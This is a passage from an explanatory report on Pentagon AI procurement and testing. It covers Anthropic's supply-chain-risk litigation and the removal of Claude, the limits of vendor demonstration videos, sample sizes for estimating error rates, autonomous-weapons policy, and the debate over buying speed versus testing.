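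The second case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, the judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed limited financial harm to one company against having courts manage the military's access to AI during a war. At oral argument in May, two of the three judges worried that the model was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice.

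The court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25, with Henderson dissenting. In the majority opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk that the 2018 law covers. A military can reasonably worry about an unpredictable model, but that worry applies equally to the models that replaced Claude. The difference was Anthropic's restrictions, and the appeals court was more willing than Lin to let the Pentagon treat those as a security matter.

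CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. CCIA, a technology trade group, had joined a brief on Anthropic's side, but its concern also applies to other companies. Any supplier that negotiates hard over terms of use would want to know what conduct could count as a risk.

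On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. If it doesn't, the designation under the 2018 law stands, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

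### Taking Claude out

Claude was hard to remove because other companies had built it into their own systems. In March, CDAO's head, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin replacing the Anthropic products used in the war with Iran (*Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that the command running the war had used Claude for tasks including "target identification". When Bloomberg later asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

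His answer fits the court's finding that Anthropic can't see how the military uses its model. The finding helps the company rebut the charge that it might interfere with operations. It also means its two limits were only written promises, which the company had no technical way to enforce.

The Pentagon also moved the deadline. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days in early March, then restarted the 180 days with a nearly identical memo on April 2. The second memo, obtained by Breaking Defense (2026), set the deadline at September 29 and no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". It came a week after Lin's temporary order, which may explain the change.

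Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models by September 10. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him saying that the Maven Smart System had switched months before and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The BBC reported in October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

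Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He offered no measurements, and as a party to the dispute he had a motive to say this. His stronger argument was that relying on any single model had been a mistake, because the leading developer can change from month to month.

The break was also less complete across the government than the February orders implied. In April, Anthropic was discussing its new Mythos model with White House officials. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was starting to use the model, according to news reports cited by the court.

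### What a listing is worth to a designated company

An awardable video would currently be of little use to Anthropic. In a March memo, Davies told commanders to remove the company's products from what the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described as various "lists and markets" that help the department buy technology. The court didn't name Tradewinds in its summary, but the Marketplace fits the description. Even if a video stayed up, a panel's approval would satisfy only the competition requirement. It wouldn't override an exclusion on security grounds, and a contracting officer who ignored such an exclusion would be taking a serious risk.

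Pentagon officials could allow some use of Anthropic's AI to continue past the six-month ramp-down, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). But an exemption meant to keep an existing system running is a poor basis for a new sale.

A win before the full appeals court would not be enough either, because the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, as Lin noted, and no court is likely to order it to buy Claude. Hegseth's January order would still apply, since it covers every contract for AI services, including purchases through the Marketplace. If Anthropic kept its two limits, it and the Pentagon would reach the same impasse as in February, but faster. Awardable status would become useful again if the two sides settled on terms, but by then they would already be negotiating directly.

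The designation matters more for small companies that build on Claude. Suppose the repair-report tool runs on Claude, and the company's video passed in January 2026. The tool is awardable, but the maintenance chief may not know which model it uses unless the company disclosed it, as CDAO asks companies to do. Her contract might now require the company to certify that it uses no Anthropic products.

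Those certifications vary considerably, so a supplier to several contractors may receive different forms in the same week. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) has seen large contractors ask suppliers either to confirm, after a full audit, that they have no Anthropic products or to attach a plan for removing them by a fixed date. Most certifications cover only military work, but some arguably extend beyond it.

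The government's lawyers took a narrower view in the California case. They said the designation under section 3252 would not stop a contractor from using Claude for nonmilitary work, or even from using it under a general license to write software for a military system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Lin later struck down that designation, and a cautious supplier wouldn't assume that the assurances also apply to the one the appeals court upheld.

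The repair-report company could replace Claude with another model. Its product would then differ from the one the panel assessed and might make different errors. The rules don't let the company edit the old video. It would also have to check the new developer's terms. Under Hegseth's order, the maintenance chief's contract must allow any lawful use, and a startup can't safely promise that if its model's license prohibits some of those uses.

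## What a short video can show about an AI system

Before the Air Force maintenance chief lets her mechanics depend on the repair-report tool, she needs to answer four questions:

- Is the idea useful?
- Does the product work as the company claims?
- Is it secure?
- Is it reliable and lawful for the particular job she has in mind?

The panel judges the video mostly on whether the system would be useful. Experts in the field can tell in five minutes whether a tool that finds recurring faults would help a maintenance unit.

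A short video shows less about whether the product works. An expert might notice an implausible method, such as one that needs data the Air Force doesn't collect. But in version 9.4 of its announcement, CDAO asks for cited data and a demonstration or case study, not for a test report or a working copy of the software. The company also chooses its own readiness level. Level 8 is supposed to mean that the technology has been "proven to work in its final form", but the company doesn't have to submit evidence for this.

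The panel doesn't score security, and a recording would reveal little about it. *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), cites a September 2025 memo in which the Army described "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system from Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and other contractors. The Army could not control what users could see or do. It said it had fixed the problems immediately. A demonstration would probably not have revealed these problems, because it normally shows one authorized user doing what the designers expected.

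Reliability and lawfulness depend on how a product is used, and the panel doesn't assess products for any particular use. The same image-recognition software could count trucks in a depot or pick out vehicles for an airstrike. An error rate that is a nuisance when counting trucks could get people killed in an airstrike, so only a buyer with a specific use in mind can decide what is good enough.

### Demonstrations and error rates

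Suppose a company's video shows its tool sorting five repair reports correctly. A tool that gets one report in five wrong on average would still sort all five correctly about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

If a tool fails on a share *p* of reports, and the reports are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below some limit sets *p* to that limit and increases *n* until this chance drops to 5 percent. A tool that fails at that limit would then succeed on all *n* reports at most one time in 20.

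| Failure rate to rule out | Successes in a row needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives nearly the same answers. By this standard, five successes rule out only failure rates above about 45 percent. If the tool gets one report wrong, the tester needs 473 reports instead of 299 to rule out a 1 percent failure rate.

All these figures assume that someone picked the reports at random, but a company making a pitch picks examples that show its product at its best. If its tool failed on half of 50 reports, the company would still have 25 successes to choose from. A chosen demonstration shows that the tool can do the task at least sometimes, which is worth knowing about a new product, but it sets no useful limit on the failure rate.

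The maintenance chief could measure the rate herself fairly easily. She could draw 299 old reports at random from her office's archive, run them through the tool and have a mechanic check the results. At two minutes per report, this would take about ten hours.

She would have to choose the reports carefully. If they all came from one base, the result might not hold at another where mechanics use different abbreviations. The tool could also have a low overall error rate and still make the errors that matter most. If 2 percent of reports describe a dangerous recurring fault, a random sample of 299 would include only about six such reports. To rule out a tool that misses more than 5 percent of those faults, she would need 59 of them, which would take a random sample of about 2,950. Asking engineers for past reports they know describe dangerous faults would be quicker.

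It is much harder to get enough test cases for a system that detects incoming missiles. Real examples are rare, and a live test needs a range, a crew and a target. Testers can run thousands of simulations instead, but the reliability of the results depends on how closely the simulations resemble combat.

### When the model changes

A test result applies only to the version tested. Suppose the chief's August test finds no errors in 299 reports, and in October the company moves its tool to a newer language model. The new model may be better overall but still misread an abbreviation that the old one handled correctly, so she can no longer rely on the August result to know how often the tool fails.

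If the chief kept the reports and the mechanic's answers, she could run the new version on the same set in an afternoon. If it disagreed with the earlier answers on 12 reports, the mechanic would have to check only those 12. The chief should not share the test reports with the company, which could tune its product to them, and she should add new ones from time to time.

New versions of an AI system can arrive quickly. A Pentagon official told The Philadelphia Inquirer about the four-day integration of a Gemini model as proof of the military's agility. In four days, testers could rerun a stored test but couldn't complete a new trial with users in several units.

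A buyer can avoid surprises by freezing the model's version, but she will then miss later improvements. She can also have the contract name the exact version, require the supplier to announce changes, and let her test them before they take effect. Similarly, Toh and Ayoub recommend that the department as a whole negotiate enough access to suppliers' data to audit commercial systems and monitor their risks.

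President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, bars companies from disabling models the military has already deployed, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026). Updates that make a tool worse are a separate problem, and buyers still need tests to catch them.

### Who checks the product after the video

Several kinds of check can follow an awardable rating, but most of them apply only to certain products.

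| Check | Who performs it | When it is mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with users | The buying office | Only if the contract or program requires it |
| Developmental testing, against the design | The program office and the contractor | For formal development programs; a purchase of finished software may have none |
| Operational testing, by ordinary users in realistic conditions | The armed services' test organizations, with oversight from a central Pentagon office for listed programs | By law, for major weapons programs before full production |
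| Security review | The official responsible for the network | For software that will run on a military network |
| Legal review | Military or Pentagon lawyers | For every new weapon |
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | For autonomous weapons, with exceptions |

The repair-report tool is not a weapon and is far too small to count as a major program, so the only check it is certain to get is the security review that leads to an authority to operate. That review assesses whether the software endangers the network, so a tool could pass it and still sort reports badly. The chief can measure the error rate, but no general rule requires her to.

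The military has often relied on suppliers to check themselves. In 2021, the Defense Innovation Unit asked vendors to fill out worksheets on topics such as how they evaluated their systems and prevented manipulation. Toh and Ayoub report that the unit reviewed the effort a year later and found that contractors tended to leave out sensitive information and even basic details of how their algorithms worked, and that the Pentagon lacked "appropriate personnel or tools" to assess the answers. In 2025, the unit removed the guidelines behind the worksheets from its website.

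The Pentagon also had Scale AI, which sells it large language models, develop a framework for testing military uses of such models. A company that builds these systems knows a lot about how they fail, but it has a financial interest in tests that its own products pass. Some industry leaders want to go further and let "more mature vendors" certify that they have tested their own software sufficiently.

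### Rules for autonomous weapons

Marketplace companies can offer products meant to make weapons deadlier or reduce human control of military equipment, so some of these products could fall under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets on its own once switched on. A drone that finds a vehicle and fires on it without anyone's approval would qualify. A drone that attacks only a target its operator has selected is semi-autonomous and normally does not need the directive's senior review.

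The Pentagon allows autonomous weapons. Before development begins, senior officials check that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Before the weapon is fielded, they must also verify that the military can use it lawfully. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon can need a new review if the developer substantially changes its algorithms after approval.

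Many AI products with military uses fall outside these rules. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The exclusion probably covers Google's awardable cyber operations product. The directive also lacks specific testing protocols for AI, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out.

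Software that recommends targets is a harder case. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the decision to strike is moving into the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets, while people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile. CSIS wants that software to count as a weapon system if it can select and engage targets without an operator. Under that definition, a company could need a senior review for software that runs entirely on a server.

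Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous because of "doctrine and policy alone", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A commander could therefore change how such a weapon behaves in combat without anyone changing its software.

The Pentagon disclosed in 2019 that no weapon had ever had to undergo the senior review, and in 2023 it declined to say whether that was still true. Officials can waive the review for an "urgent military need", which the directive doesn't define. Since 2025, Congress has required the Pentagon to report waivers to the defense committees.

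Toh and Ayoub object to a change in the directive's testing standard. The 2012 version called for tests to "ensure" that systems were robust enough to minimize failures such as unintended attacks on civilians, while the 2023 version calls for tests that "provide sufficient confidence". The newer wording is more realistic, since even 2,995 trials without a failure show only that a failure rate above 0.1 percent is unlikely. But the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient or how testers should demonstrate it, so a program office under pressure to deliver could settle for very little.

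### Testing staff and AI policy in 2025 and 2026

The central office that oversees operational testing is now much smaller. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian staff to 30 positions. He argued that some of its work was redundant or not required by law and did not support "operational agility or resource efficiency", according to the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025).

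The office's authorized civilian positions fell from 89 that May to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to the GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of programs it oversees also fell, for several reasons, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee programs. Staff told the GAO that they had more programs than they could handle, sometimes in areas they didn't know well. They thought this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

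Most Marketplace products would never have been on the office's list, so the cuts have little effect on how the military tests a repair-report tool. They matter more when an AI product becomes part of a large weapons program. The GAO's evidence concerns capacity and risk, and the agency did not identify a faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts.

The White House changed the wider policy in June 2026, when President Trump's NSPM-11 replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum, NSM-25. Biden's memorandum required agencies to assess and test "high-impact" uses of AI, though officials could waive the requirements on broad grounds. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from putting caution first to putting speed first.

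NSPM-11 also aims to improve testing. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), commits agencies to ensuring that the systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable". The memorandum orders an AI test range and standard methods for testing and validation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. Standard methods would help small buyers like the maintenance chief, who now has to design her own test. How much they help will depend on whether offices outside the big weapons programs can use them.

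Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a published revision. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had written to Hegseth to warn that a rapid update could endanger US troops and allies, and to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing. Annual review makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, but the Pentagon could use it to tighten the rules or to loosen them.

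Two later measures were also about speed. In September, the Pentagon's chief information officer introduced procedures for "Accelerated Mission Software", which cover AI-assisted software development (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). In November, Hegseth issued a memo meant to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

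### How AI has performed in military use

There is little public data on how well the military's AI tools work. Tradewinds' accounts of its own sales contain praise from sellers and customers but no measured error rates. The best-known numbers come from larger programs with no known link to the Marketplace.

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the targeting tools developed under Project Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent of the time in snow. Soldiers were correct 84 percent of the time. In a 2021 Air Force test, a target recognition system correctly detected missile threats only 25 percent of the time, because the sensor footage came from a different angle than its training footage. Toh and Ayoub, who cite both results, don't give the number of trials.

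These figures are also old, and image recognition has improved much since then, so they are a poor guide to what the military could buy today. They are more useful as a warning that results depend on conditions. A company could have made an impressive video of either system by filming in clear weather or from the right camera angle.

The Army's augmented reality headset shows what can happen when a buyer doesn't decide in advance what to measure. In 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion to develop it. The next year, the Pentagon's inspector general found that program officials had not set basic measures for whether soldiers would be comfortable using the headset in battle. At a 2023 hearing, a congressman revealed that most soldiers who tried it had reported at least one physical impairment. By then the program had cost around $1.5 billion. Anduril took over as lead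 contractor in 2025.

Field exercises have revealed problems too. During an exercise off California, the Navy had trouble coordinating drone boats built by BlackSea Technologies that ran on Anduril's software, and it stopped work for a safety review. Anduril said it later fixed the mismatch between the two companies' systems. Each company could have made an accurate video about its own product without showing the fault, since it appeared only when the products were used together.

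Officials' recent accounts are more favorable, but they are opinions. At an event in November 2026, Paul Damchik, a technical adviser for Army intelligence, said that automated target recognition had "really earned its place" and had taken a huge burden off analysts. But he said that vendors kept overpromising on automated intelligence analysis, and that it "doesn't exist today". Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, valued AI for human resources and logistics work but saw it as an aid to staff, not a replacement. Mitchell (2026) reported both men's views in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, and neither man gave an error rate.

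Damchik's praise is consistent with the earlier Maven results. The software may have improved, or it may save analysts time even with a fairly high error rate, as long as they check what it finds. That condition is hard to meet, because people under pressure tend to defer to automated recommendations. To judge how well analysts work with the software, the military would have to measure how often both are wrong.

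### Speed and scrutiny

Critics argue that the Pentagon is speeding up purchases while cutting back the work that would catch bad products. Toh and Ayoub point to the smaller testing staff, the weak AI safeguards, and the wider use of agreements called "other transactions", which are exempt from many of the rules that protect against waste. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* quotes experts with similar worries, including one who thinks these agreements are a perfect way to arrange "sweetheart deals". The Bulletin acknowledges that it is too early to see the broad effects of the recent changes.

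Tradewinds' defenders can answer that the video is only a first screen. A panel that rejects weak ideas in a month gives buyers more time to test the good ones, and a long written proposal doesn't contain an error rate either, unless the buyer asks for one. This is a strong defense of the video format but a weaker one of the whole process, because the law treats the screen as the competition and doesn't require a second check of whether ordinary software works.

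Slow buying also has drawbacks, since the military keeps using whatever it already has. Christian Brose, an executive at the defense company Anduril, has described service members juggling a dozen chat windows and copying information by hand between machines, which is slow and invites mistakes. He has a commercial interest in replacing such systems, but the problem he describes is real. A new tool's error rate should be judged against that of the current method, and even the soldiers in the Maven comparison misidentified the tank 16 percent of the time.

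CSIS argues for speed on military grounds, saying that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia deploys autonomous systems in Ukraine and learns from every engagement. Its main example of success is Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, which volunteers began as a digital map in 2016 and expanded as soldiers asked for more. Delta supports getting software to users early, but it is weaker evidence for skipping tests, because soldiers were in effect testing it every day and its developers responded to what they found.

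The two camps agree more than their rhetoric suggests. CSIS wants the military to experiment in its own training exercises and study where autonomous systems fail before giving them more autonomy. Toh and Ayoub want realistic testing in controlled settings, overseen by a larger independent staff. They disagree mainly about whether the military should wait for stronger safeguards before expanding its use of AI.

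The evidence on either side is thin. The headset purchase supports the critics, because the Army used an other transaction agreement and spent heavily before it knew whether soldiers could wear the headset. But Army officials had failed to define their measures, which can also happen in a slow purchase. To find out whether speed itself does harm, someone would have to compare how often similar products bought quickly and slowly failed in use. Neither the Pentagon nor its critics have published such a comparison.

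The time needed for careful testing also varies widely between products. Checking 299 repair reports would take a mechanic about ten hours, and the median Marketplace purchase takes 45 days, so the maintenance chief could measure the tool's error rate before signing without delaying the contract. A weapon that chooses its own targets might need months of trials on a range, and the military would have to decide how much delay to accept for a more reliable answer.
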